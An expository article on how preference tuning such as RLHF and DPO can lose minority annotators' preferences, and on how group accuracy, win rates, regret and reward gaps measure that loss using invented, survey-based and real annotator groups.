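# Measuring Whether Aligned Language Models Keep Minority Preferences

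## What does it mean for an aligned model to lose a minority's preferences?

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then tune it on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. This tuning is a standard way of aligning a model, in the narrow sense of fitting its behaviour to what people want from it. The developer recruits many annotators to compare answers, and they do not all want the same things. Ordinary tuning pools their judgements and fits one model to the pool. When a large group and a small group disagree, that model can follow the large one.

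A minority group here is a set of annotators who supply a small share of the comparisons and have different preferences from the other annotators. It may be a demographic minority or, for example, the 20% of annotators who like short answers.

Annotators disagree often enough for this to matter. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels behind two datasets whose publishers had previously released only one merged verdict per pair. Annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste (over length, technicality or formatting) or from prompts that could be read in two ways. Among the disagreements the researchers categorised by hand, errors in the responses contributed to 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. However, these are disagreements between individuals,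 and the counts do not show that they correspond to differences between larger groups.

Not every lost preference is worth keeping. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should know about a misconception that half of people hold, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Tuning is meant to be selective, so measuring a loss does not establish whether it is a problem.

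### From comparisons to a tuned model

The raw material is the preference pair: a prompt x with two responses, one of which an annotator chose over the other. Write y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one. To learn from such pairs, a developer needs some assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a choice depend only on the difference between two rewards:

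P(A chosen over B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

People choose A 50% of the time when the two rewards are equal, and 80% of the time when A's reward is 1.386 higher. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these percentages.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older method, developers fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to produce responses with high reward. They also penalise the language model for diverging from a reference model, usually a copy of the language model from just before preference tuning. A positive number β sets the strength of this penalty.

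Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. Their argument starts from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the tuned model gives response y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability under the reference model. The best model for a reward r is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

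where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

So any tuned model has an implied reward, which can be read off from how far it has raised or lowered each response's probability relative to the reference. Z(x) is awkward to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry needs only differences between responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is the reward margin of a pair:

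m = β ln(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))

The DPO loss is the average of −ln σ(m) over all pairs. Training lowers it by making chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and the largest updates come from pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

This formula doesn't include who made each comparison, so a group counts in proportion to the number of pairs it supplies. This is what average-case training means. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) says that this approach assumes uniform preferences, and that this assumption often skews models toward the majority.

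### One pair, two groups

Suppose that, of two responses to a single prompt, 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B, and all of their labels go into training.

At the start, the tuned model is identical to the reference, so the margin m of A over B is 0 and every comparison pushes with a weight of 0.5. The majority's combined push toward A is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the minority's push toward B is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so the margin grows. As it grows, the majority's comparisons push less, because the model already ranks A above B, and the minority's push more. The two sides balance when σ(m) = 0.8, or m = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.386, where each pushes with 0.16.

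| | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) | All annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after tuning | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Loss before tuning | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Loss after tuning | 0.223 | 1.609 | 0.500 |

Accuracy here is the share of a group's comparisons that the model's rewards rank as the group did. The average loss, which was the training objective, fell, but the minority's loss more than doubled.

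*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model fitted to pooled data converges to the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by each group's share. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in two small models during DPO training. Margins rose on majority pairs but stayed negative and kept falling on minority pairs.

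The reward in the example still reflects the minority, since a margin of 1.386 stands for 80% and not 100%. The text that the model produces reflects the minority much less, because the exact solution divides the reward by β. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes β = 0.1 as a common default. At that value, a margin of 1.386 multiplies the odds of A over B by e^13.86, or about a million. If the reference model was equally likely to give either response, the fully tuned model would almost never give B. Real training may stop well short of that optimum, but it pushes in the same direction, so a four-to-one split among people can turn into near-certainty in the output.

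A minority's preferences are often removed from the data before training starts. Zhang and colleagues note that developers of reward models usually merge annotators' labels by majority vote, which turns an 80/20 split into 100/0. Zhang's team also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on every individual label, but the reward differences were still similar for pairs of responses that annotators disagreed on and pairs they agreed on.

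### Opposed, compatible and under-learned preferences

The 80/20 example is the hardest case because the two groups want opposite things. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) gives a more everyday example, in which one annotator loves iced coffee and another prefers hot. In the paper's toy model, their strong but opposing choices average out to near 50% over large regions, and a model that assumes a single annotator captures neither person's taste.

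When two groups prefer opposite responses, no single ordering can satisfy both, and any accuracy gained for one group is lost for the other. A developer can still compromise by holding the margin at 0, which gives both groups a loss of 0.693, the lowest possible loss for whichever group does worse. Another option is to identify the group in the prompt. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add a description of the group, which turns one prompt with contradictory labels into two prompts with consistent labels. This helps only if the group is known when the model is in use.

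One response can also sometimes satisfy groups that want different things. Chakraborty and colleagues simulated two groups with different preferences about film reviews. The majority, with 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews and did not care about length, while the minority, with 20%, preferred short reviews and did not care about sentiment. Ordinary RLHF on the pooled data taught GPT-2, a small, old language model, to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. When the researchers trained for the worse-off group instead, a single model wrote reviews that were both positive and short, which shows that the minority's loss under ordinary RLHF was avoidable.

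*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) examines which feedback to collect on a limited budget. Maximising the average benefit can leave some groups below their minimum requirements, even when the budget was enough to meet every group's.

Compatible preferences are easy to mistake for opposed ones when the only evidence is pairwise comparisons. The two film-review groups will disagree when choosing between a long rave and a short, lukewarm review, so however a model ranks the two, it will contradict one group's preference. Both groups would like a short rave, but the pair doesn't include one.

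Finally, a model may serve a group badly simply because it saw too few of that group's comparisons to learn what they want. A single model can in principle satisfy a group like this, given more data or more weight on the data there is. Ramesh and colleagues name both imbalanced data and groups that are inherently harder to learn as sources of disparity. An older paper on classifiers, *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), offers a useful way to pull such causes apart. It splits the gap between two groups' error rates into

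- bias, where the type of model is not flexible enough to fit both groups;
- variance, which can come from a small sample, and which more data may reduce;
- noise, which no model can remove without measuring something further.

Under-learned preferences are largely a variance problem. Opposed preferences behave like noise because the same prompt and responses have contradictory labels. More of the same data will not help, since it does not record who is asking.

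Published scores often fail to separate these causes. Imai and colleagues found that, after DPO on two datasets of real annotators, education groups with fewer comparisons tended to have lower margins. Either scarce data or a real difference in taste would produce that pattern. Similarly, suppose a model orders 70% of a minority's pairs correctly. If the minority disagrees with the majority on the other 30%, the model may have learned the majority's preferences perfectly. If the groups agree on every pair, all of the model's errors are failures to learn. A better test would add comparisons from the minority while holding the group's weight in training fixed, and check whether the minority's score rises without the majority's falling.

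### Retention needs a baseline

A model has lost a preference if it shows less of that preference than some baseline does. Retention is how much of a group's preference signal remains after tuning, relative to a stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can change whether the model counts as having lost the preference.

One natural baseline is the model before tuning. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, explain that a raw score is not enough because it mixes what the base model already did with what the tuning added. They were discussing side effects of tuning, but the same reasoning applies to preferences. Comparing the model before and after tuning can reveal a loss. For example, *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that survey-based tuning in a Nigerian setting generally raised overall alignment but reduced the models' fit to the most marginalised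 cohort.

Comparing a tuned model with the untuned one can also miss a relative loss, in which a group falls further behind other groups. Zhao and colleagues tuned models toward 13 American demographic groups, one group at a time, with equal amounts of data for the groups they compared. DPO improved every group's match over the untuned model, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups grew on all five demographic dimensions, clearly on three of them.

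The alternative is to compare the shared model with the best model for the group alone. Chakraborty and colleagues define their alignment gap this way, as the reward the group loses by getting the shared model instead. *PAFO* (2026) takes a reward model trained on everyone's data, fine-tunes it on the minority's, and treats the resulting performance as the best possible for that group. This standard is stricter, and no shared model can meet it when groups have opposed preferences. But if minority data is scarce, the comparison model may itself be poor, which makes the shared model's shortfall look smaller than it is.

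The field has no standard retention score. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, surveyed 70 works and declined to impose a universal metric. They ask researchers making a claim to state whose preferences define success, how they collected the judgements and which metric they used to test it. For any claim about a subgroup, they also ask for group sizes and uncertainty. By that standard, "the model keeps 90% of the minority's preferences" needs at least a baseline and a measure before it counts as a finding.

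Measures with the same name can use different baselines. The DPO margin compares the tuned model with the reference model, so it is exactly 0 before tuning and measures only change. Imai and colleagues compute their preference margin from the tuned model's probabilities alone, so it also reflects any preference the model had before tuning. If the reference model gave B a much higher probability than A, a tuned model could have a negative DPO margin on the minority's pair and still give B more often than A.

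## How are group accuracy, win rates and reward gaps calculated, and when do they disagree?

Most tests of whether a model keeps a group's preferences start from held-out pairs, which are comparisons that the group's annotators made but the developer kept out of training. The simplest measure is the share of those pairs that the model orders as the annotators did. If group g has n_g held-out pairs, its group preference accuracy is

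A_g = (number of the group's pairs where the model scores the chosen response higher) / n_g

The score can be a reward model's output, the reward implied by DPO, or the probability that the language model gives to the response.

With K groups and N pairs in total, there are four common ways to summarise the group accuracies:

- micro average: Σ n_g A_g / N, so each pair counts equally
- macro average: Σ A_g / K, so each group counts equally
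- worst-group accuracy: the lowest A_g
- best-to-worst gap: the highest A_g minus the lowest

Suppose a large group supplies 80% of the pairs and a small group supplies the other 20%. A developer has to choose between three tuned models. The best value of each summary is in bold.

| | Large group | Small group | Micro average | Macro average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | **0.72** | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
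| Model 2 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.68 | **0.65** | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| Model 3 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.00** |

A developer would choose Model 1 by the micro average, Model 2 by worst-group accuracy or the macro average, and Model 3 by the gap. Out of 1,000 pairs, Model 2 gets 40 more of the small group's pairs right than Model 1 does, but 80 fewer of the large group's. It therefore gets 40 fewer pairs right overall, although its accuracy is 20 percentage points higher for the small group and 10 points lower for the large one.

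Model 3 is hard to defend, because both groups do better under Model 2. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, where a developer closes a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone. They were writing about classifiers, such as those used in cancer screening, and recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for every group instead of minimising the differences. The equivalent for preference tuning would be a minimum acceptable worst-group accuracy. The gap is still worth reporting, but only next to the group scores.

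The macro average has a different weakness because it depends on where the researcher draws the group boundaries. Suppose the large group consists of four age bands with equal accuracy. If the researcher counts each band as a group, the macro average is 0.72 for Model 1 and 0.68 for Model 2, so Model 1 now scores higher. Worst-group accuracy doesn't change in this case. In general, splitting groups can only lower it or leave it unchanged, and very small groups have noisier scores.

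Papers often report an "average" or "total" without saying how it weights the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of two simulated groups. As the mixture went from 1:1 to 10:1, accuracy for the group whose share shrank fell from 0.704 to 0.42, and total accuracy fell from 0.686 to 0.568. This total is the plain mean of the two groups' accuracies. If it had weighted the groups by their shares of the mixture, it would have barely changed, from 0.686 to 0.689.

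The order of the calculation also affects the result. *APPA* (2026), which presents a method for tuning on several groups' preferences, first averages each group's scores over all test questions and then takes the mean and the minimum over groups. Suppose group 1 scores 1 on one question and 0 on another, while group 2 scores 0 and 1. The minimum of the group averages is 0.5, even though each question has a group that scores 0. This order is reasonable if the aim is to avoid always neglecting the same group, but it can hide that a model favors one group or the other on every question.

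### Turning accuracy into retention

We need a baseline to measure how much of the small group's preferences each model kept. Suppose the untuned model scores 0.50 on the small group's pairs, and a model tuned only on that group scores 0.75.

| | Small group's accuracy | Change from untuned model | Share of group-only accuracy | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 53% | −40% |
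| Model 2 | 0.60 | +0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| Model 3 | 0.58 | +0.08 | 77% | 32% |

The last column is (A − 0.50) / (0.75 − 0.50), which is the model's improvement over the untuned model divided by the group-only model's improvement, the largest shown to be possible. So Model 2 has retained either 80% or 40% of the small group's preferences, depending on the formula. The 80% overstates retention, since a model that guessed at random would get 0.50 and so "retain" 67%.

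*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a score like the one in the last column. It reports that general-purpose reward models, when choosing among candidate texts for a particular person, captured at most 23% of the improvement a perfect chooser could have achieved. Such scores become unstable when the two baselines are close together. If the group-only model had scored 0.52 instead of 0.75, Model 2 would have captured 500% of the attainable gain.

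A group-only model that scores 0.75 isn't necessarily poor, because members of a group disagree with each other. If 75% of them prefer the same response in every pair, no model can expect to beat 0.75 without knowing which member is asking. The highest accuracy a model can expect is lower for groups with more internal disagreement. Comparing raw accuracies can therefore make a divided group look neglected when the model is serving it about as well as any single model could.

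### The smallest group may not be the worst off

Worst-group accuracy measures how well a model treats a minority only if that minority has the lowest score. Ramesh and colleagues tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Groups 2 and 5 did worst. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, with 712 items, and China, which had the least, with 309, was not among the worst. Both low-scoring groups were already behind before preference tuning, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to the base model.

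This means that a method can raise worst-group accuracy while harming the smallest group. Suppose three groups supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the pairs, and a developer tries a new training method:

| | Group with 60% | Group with 30% | Group with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| New method | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.62 |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.62, the micro average rises from 0.650 to 0.674, the gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.10, and the macro average stays at 0.667. None of these measures got worse, but the smallest group lost 3 percentage points and now has the lowest accuracy. A paper that claims to protect minorities should therefore report the smallest group's accuracy separately, along with which group scored lowest before and after.

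### Margins add strength, but have no common scale

Accuracy treats a pair that the model gets right by a hair the same as one it gets right by a mile. The mean reward margin keeps that information:

M_g = (1 / n_g) Σ mᵢ

where mᵢ is the margin on the group's i-th pair. The trouble is that a few pairs can dominate a mean. Suppose a model has a margin of −0.1 on nine of a group's pairs and +3 on the tenth. The mean margin is +0.21, yet the model orders nine of the ten pairs wrongly. The loss would not reveal the problem either. It averages 0.675 over the ten pairs, slightly better than the 0.693 of an untuned model. So the worst-group loss, which Ramesh and colleagues report next to accuracy, needs the accuracy beside it.

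Margins from different models may also be in different units. In the earlier example where 80% of annotators preferred A to B, full tuning gives a DPO margin of 1.386 for any β, because the DPO margin includes β as a factor. But tuning shifts the raw difference in log-probabilities by 13.86 when β is 0.1 and by 138.6 when β is 0.01, so two models could learn the same preference and still have raw margins that differ about tenfold.

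Imai and colleagues use a raw preference margin to compare ordinary DPO, with β fixed at 0.1, to their own method, which learns a distribution of β values during training. Part of any difference in margins between the two could therefore be a difference in scale. Comparing groups within one model avoids this problem, but response length can still affect the size of the margins. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces the model writes one at a time), so groups whose pairs contain longer responses may have larger positive or negative margins.

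### Ordering two answers and writing a good one

The two accuracy measures for a model tuned with DPO can disagree on the same pair. Reward accuracy counts a pair as correct if the DPO margin is positive, meaning that tuning made the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Ranking accuracy, also called log-probability accuracy, counts it as correct only if the tuned model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

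Suppose the reference model was 20 times as likely to give the rejected response as the chosen one, and tuning reduces this to 5 times. At β = 0.1 the DPO margin is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. This is positive, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. It counts as wrong for ranking accuracy, because the tuned model is still five times as likely to give the response that the group rejected. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) consider ranking accuracy more important in practice, because the text users get depends on the tuned model's own probabilities, not on their ratio to the reference model's.

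The difference is large in real models. Chen and colleagues found that several open models, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT, had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets. They also tracked Pythia 2.8B, a small research model, through DPO training. At the lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the margins on pairs already in the right order.

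This could matter a lot for minorities. If the reference model leans towards what the majority likes, a larger share of the minority's pairs need reversing, and DPO seems to be bad at reversing pairs. This is a guess, because Chen and colleagues didn't divide their annotators into groups. But it is a good reason to report ranking accuracy by group, and not just reward accuracy or margins.

Ranking accuracy depends on response length. Longer texts tend to have lower probabilities, so before any tuning, ranking accuracy may be high for a group that prefers short answers and low for one that prefers detailed answers. Dividing each log-probability by the length of the response reduces this effect. However, as Chen and colleagues point out, it's unclear how to generate text from length-adjusted probabilities, so the adjusted score may not reflect how the model behaves.

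A deeper limitation is that both versions of accuracy compare two texts that somebody else chose, and the model may be unlikely to write either of them. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) explains that DPO training can lower the loss by correcting the order of two responses in the data, while also moving probability towards worse responses that aren't in the data. The model's answers can therefore get worse even as the loss falls.

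When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and used GPT-4 to judge 500 of its responses, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Once the model had moved far enough from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still falling. This was one small model on one dataset, but work on reward models has found a similar problem. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) cites several studies to support the view that high accuracy on familiar kinds of pairs doesn't guarantee good behaviour after tuning.

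So accuracy on a small group's preferences could rise while the group's members come to like the model's answers less. One way to check is to adapt the design of *Personalized RewardBench* (2026). It starts with the same small language model each time, uses different reward models either to select its responses or to train it, and compares the quality of the resulting responses with each reward model's accuracy on individual users' preferences. Making the same comparison for groups would show whether group accuracy can stand in for group satisfaction.

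### Win rates by group

A win rate avoids the fixed pairs by using the text that the model actually writes. For a group g, it is

W_g = average of P_g(y preferred to y₀ | x)

where x is a test prompt, y is the tuned model's response, y₀ is a baseline model's response, and P_g is the probability that a member of group g prefers the first to the second. The average runs over prompts and over responses sampled from both models.

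Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate is the only evaluation that matters if preference data is all we have. They prove that only forms of win rate both increase with the probability that people prefer a response and weight prompts and responses by how often they occur. A measure without this weighting can raise a model's score for responses it never writes.

The proof does not settle how to treat groups, so evaluators still have to choose between micro averages, macro averages and minimums, as before. If the groups share the same prompts, the overall win rate is the average of the group win rates, weighted by population share. A model that wins 70% of the time with 80% of people and 40% of the time with the other 20% has an overall win rate of 64%.

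A win rate also depends on the baseline. Chakraborty and colleagues compare their models with the base model they started from, so a win rate below 50% means the group would, on balance, prefer the model without the tuning. If the baseline were another company's model, a tuned model with a 45% win rate might still be a big improvement for that group over the base model.

A baseline that is too weak will hide differences between groups. Suppose that on every prompt, a model's answer is worth 1 unit of reward more than the baseline's to the majority and 0.5 more to the minority. The Bradley-Terry win rates are then 73% and 62%, an 11-point gap. Against a baseline that both groups like 3 units less, the same model's win rates are 98% and 97%, and the gap shrinks to about 1 point. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) similarly finds that a baseline best reveals differences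 between models when it is about as capable as they are.

Win rates against one baseline can't always be converted into win rates against another. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, were rare, but the paper still concludes that rankings are highly sensitive to the choice of baseline. A 4-point discrepancy would be a serious problem for a claim about minority preferences if the claimed improvement were of a similar size.

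The judge that compares responses is usually another language model. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses according to each group's preferences, so P_g reflects GPT-4's estimate of what the group wants. Imai and colleagues also used a GPT-4 model as judge, but they don't report win rates by annotator group. Their evidence about subgroups comes entirely from margins.

### Regret, and why it can point to a different group

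Regret is the reward that a group loses by getting the shared model. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, write it as

R_g = (average r_g under the group's own best model) − (average r_g under the shared model)

where r_g is the group's reward function. For example, suppose a group values B at 1.1 more than A, which means its members choose B about 75% of the time. If the group's own best model gives B 95% of the time and the shared model gives it 5% of the time, the regret on that prompt is 0.90 × 1.1 = 0.99.

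The "alignment gap" of Chakraborty and colleagues is nearly the same as regret, but they subtract the penalty for moving away from the reference model from both terms. Their gap can't be negative, because they define the group's best model as the one that maximises reward minus this penalty. Regret leaves out the penalty, so it can be negative if a shared model has moved further from the reference and earns more reward than the group's own model. Chidambaram and colleagues count negative regret as zero when they use regret as a training target. Chen and colleagues also use "alignment gap", but for how far a model's ranking accuracy falls short of the accuracy that perfect training would give, which doesn't involve groups.

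Which group is worst off can depend on whether you measure reward or regret. Suppose the majority gets a reward of 6 and could have got 10, while the minority gets 2 and could have got 3. The minority has the lower reward, but the majority has the higher regret (4 against 1). I think regret is the better measure when the rewards come from preference pairs, because the pairs don't fix the zero point of either group's scale. Adding 5 to all of the minority's rewards would fit the same comparisons equally well and would give the majority the lower reward, but it wouldn't change the minority's regret, because the added constant cancels out.

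Regrets are still hard to compare between groups because their units depend on how consistently people choose. Under Bradley-Terry, a reward difference of 1 means that people choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time. A group whose members choose inconsistently will therefore have small reward differences and small regrets, even if its members care a great deal.

Regret can also disagree with win rate, because win rates cannot exceed 100% but rewards have no upper limit. Suppose Model X scores 6 reward units above the baseline on half of a group's prompts and ties on the rest, while Model Y scores 2 units above it on every prompt. Model X has the higher average reward relative to the baseline (3 against 2) and so the lower regret, but its win rate is 75% against Model Y's 88%.

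Regret is hard to calculate in practice because nobody observes r_g. In synthetic experiments, the researcher sets the rewards, so the calculation is easy. Ramesh and colleagues calculate regret by taking the action that the learned model ranks highest, comparing its true reward with that of the truly best action, and reporting the largest average shortfall among the groups. With language models, Chidambaram and colleagues instead tune a model for each group and use its implied reward, β ln(π_g / π₀), in place of r_g. If that model misrepresents the group's preferences, the regret will be wrong too.

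### Two meanings of "reward gap"

"Reward gap" can mean the difference in reward between the responses a group chose and those it rejected, or the difference between the average scores a reward model gives to text associated with different groups. Only the first measures whether a model has kept a group's preferences.

Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, compared average reward scores between groups. They collected 2,000 paper abstracts from each of eight academic fields, treated the fields as social groups, and had eight reward models score each abstract as a response to a request to write it. They reasoned that expert-written abstracts should be equally good in every field, so a fair reward model should give each field the same average score. For all eight models, the averages differed between fields by a statistically significant amount.

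That may be a real problem, but it isn't a loss of preferences, because no economist or physicist in this test chose between two responses. A reward model could score every economics abstract 2 points below every physics abstract and still order any two answers to an economics question exactly as economists would. Another could give every field the same average score but get all of the economists' preferences backwards.

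Song and colleagues calculate a normalised reward gap by dividing the largest difference between fields by the average score over all fields. Their values range from 9.78% to 262.89%, plus one of −111.52%. These percentages need care because adding a constant to every score changes them, even though the original and shifted reward models would train identical language models. If two fields average 1 and 3, for example, the gap is 100%, but adding 8 to every score reduces it to 20%.

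Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gets closer to measuring preferences by having seven reward models score the possible answers to opinion questions. Elle converts each model's scores into a probability for each answer and compares these probabilities with how people in different demographic groups responded. On one dataset, the match with respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 (out of 1) depending on the reward model. The ranking of groups from best to worst matched was more stable across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on a second dataset. These comparisons measure whose opinions a reward model fits. Measuring retention would also require the same scores for a baseline, such as a reward model trained only on one group's comparisons.

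## Where do the groups in these tests come from?

To test whether a model has lost a group's preferences, researchers need a group and a record of what it prefers. They have invented groups, built them from opinion surveys, recruited real annotators and recorded their demographics, and inferred groups from patterns in preference comparisons. Researchers generally learn less about real people when they have more control over what a group wants.

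### Invented groups and simulated people

Chakraborty and colleagues invented the two groups in their film-review test, one that likes positive reviews and one that likes short ones. So they knew the right answer to every comparison, and they could change a group's share of the data without changing its tastes. This makes invented groups good for testing mechanisms. If a group's accuracy drops when its share of the data shrinks and nothing else changes, the smaller share caused the drop. But invented groups can't show how often or how strongly real groups disagree, because the researchers chose both.

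A language model can also stand in for the group, using a written description, as GPT-4 did when it judged responses for Chakraborty and colleagues. If the description is just "prefers short answers", the preference is another invented one. If the persona is supposed to represent real people, someone has to compare it with those people.

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbot answers two years earlier, and had each of them talk to four models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographics, their description of their own values and their written wishes for how an AI should behave. When GPT-4o read the participant's real conversations, it picked the same favourite model as the participant 40.1% of the time. This fell to 32.3% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing.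 By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time.

However, the four models' overall popularity among simulated users correlated with their popularity among real users at 0.98 or higher. A simulation can thus get the average right while misjudging the people who differ from it, which is a problem for research on minorities.

Personas can also exaggerate a group's typical view. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model assigned a probability of 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and 0.5% to "morally acceptable". Among Russians in the survey, about 31% chose "morally unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "morally acceptable". Newer models may do better than this one or GPT-4o, but many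 of the published tests used models from the same period as these two.

### Survey answers turned into pairs

The survey data in these tests mostly comes from GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues compiled from two international surveys. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, the dataset gives the share of a country's respondents who chose each option:

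p(option | country) = respondents who chose the option / respondents who answered the question

The opinions are real, but nobody in these surveys compared two chatbot responses, so researchers have to manufacture the pairs. For example, when asked about using the army to fight drug traffickers, 84% of Mexicans were in favour, 13% were opposed, and 3% refused to answer or didn't know. Chidambaram and colleagues draw the chosen option at random according to these shares, then draw the rejected option at random from the others. The test on Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan described earlier used a simpler rule, in which the most popular option is always the chosen one. Out of 1,000 Mexican pairs, the two rules would give on average:

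| Chosen over rejected | Drawn from the shares | Most popular answer only |
|---|---|---|
| Support over oppose | 420 | 500 |
| Support over no answer | 420 | 500 |
| Oppose over support | 65 | 0 |
| Oppose over no answer | 65 | 0 |
| No answer over support | 15 | 0 |
| No answer over oppose | 15 | 0 |

Drawing from the shares preserves the split, since 420 to 65 is the same ratio as 84 to 13. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these pairs would learn a reward difference of ln(84/13), or 1.87, between supporting and opposing.

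The most-popular rule deletes the 13% before training starts. On a yes-or-no question, a country that is 51% in favour produces the same training pairs as one that is 95% in favour, and the opposite pairs from one that is 49% in favour. Because these pairs contain no minority opinions, they can't show whether a model keeps such opinions within a country, though they can still show whether it fits some countries' leading answers better than others'.

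Accuracies under the two rules also aren't comparable. Under the most-popular rule, a perfect model can always score 100%. When the pairs follow the shares, the best possible ordering gets 90.5% of the Mexican pairs right, and it would get only 62.5% on a question that splits 45/35/20.

"Minority" can also mean different things within the same dataset. Yao and colleagues built pairs for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The chosen responses follow each country's answer shares, and the rejected ones are drawn at random. Yao and colleagues count a pair as a minority pair when its chosen response expresses the least common opinion. Their finding that DPO margins kept falling on minority pairs is therefore about people with rare opinions, not people from small countries.

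Both rules treat a survey opinion as a preference about chatbots, which is questionable. A Mexican who supports using the army may still want a chatbot to explain both sides. Durmus and colleagues warn that these surveys weren't designed to evaluate language models. Drawing from the shares even turns "don't know" into a preference.

The simulated respondents' answers are also less coherent than real people's. Chidambaram and colleagues created 1,500 training users with 32 questions each, and drew the answers from country-wide shares. This discards any tendency for opinions to go together, so country is the only grouping left to find. If religious and secular Mexicans answer many questions differently, for example, the simulation doesn't reproduce those two groups.

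### Real annotators with recorded demographics

Two public datasets link real people's choices between chatbot answers to their demographics. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people recruited through an online platform. They wrote their own prompts and rated up to four answers at a time on a sliding scale, producing 68,371 ratings in 8,011 conversations with 21 models. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) releases the larger Community Alignment dataset, in which annotators picked the best of four answers.

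| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Where they are from | Born in 75 countries | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

A comparison here is one prompt with its set of answers, so it can yield several preference pairs. PRISM covers more countries but has few people from most of them, and its sample skews White, Western and educated. Anthropic's HH, an older and widely used dataset, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators but doesn't record who made each one. Imai and colleagues treat HH as a relatively homogeneous control, but its lack of group labels doesn't show that its annotators agreed.

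Who gives the feedback can matter a lot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues simulated letting samples of 100 Americans pick one existing model for everybody. Samples of white people tended to pick models that were better for the population as a whole than the models representative samples picked, but those choices left non-white people worse off.

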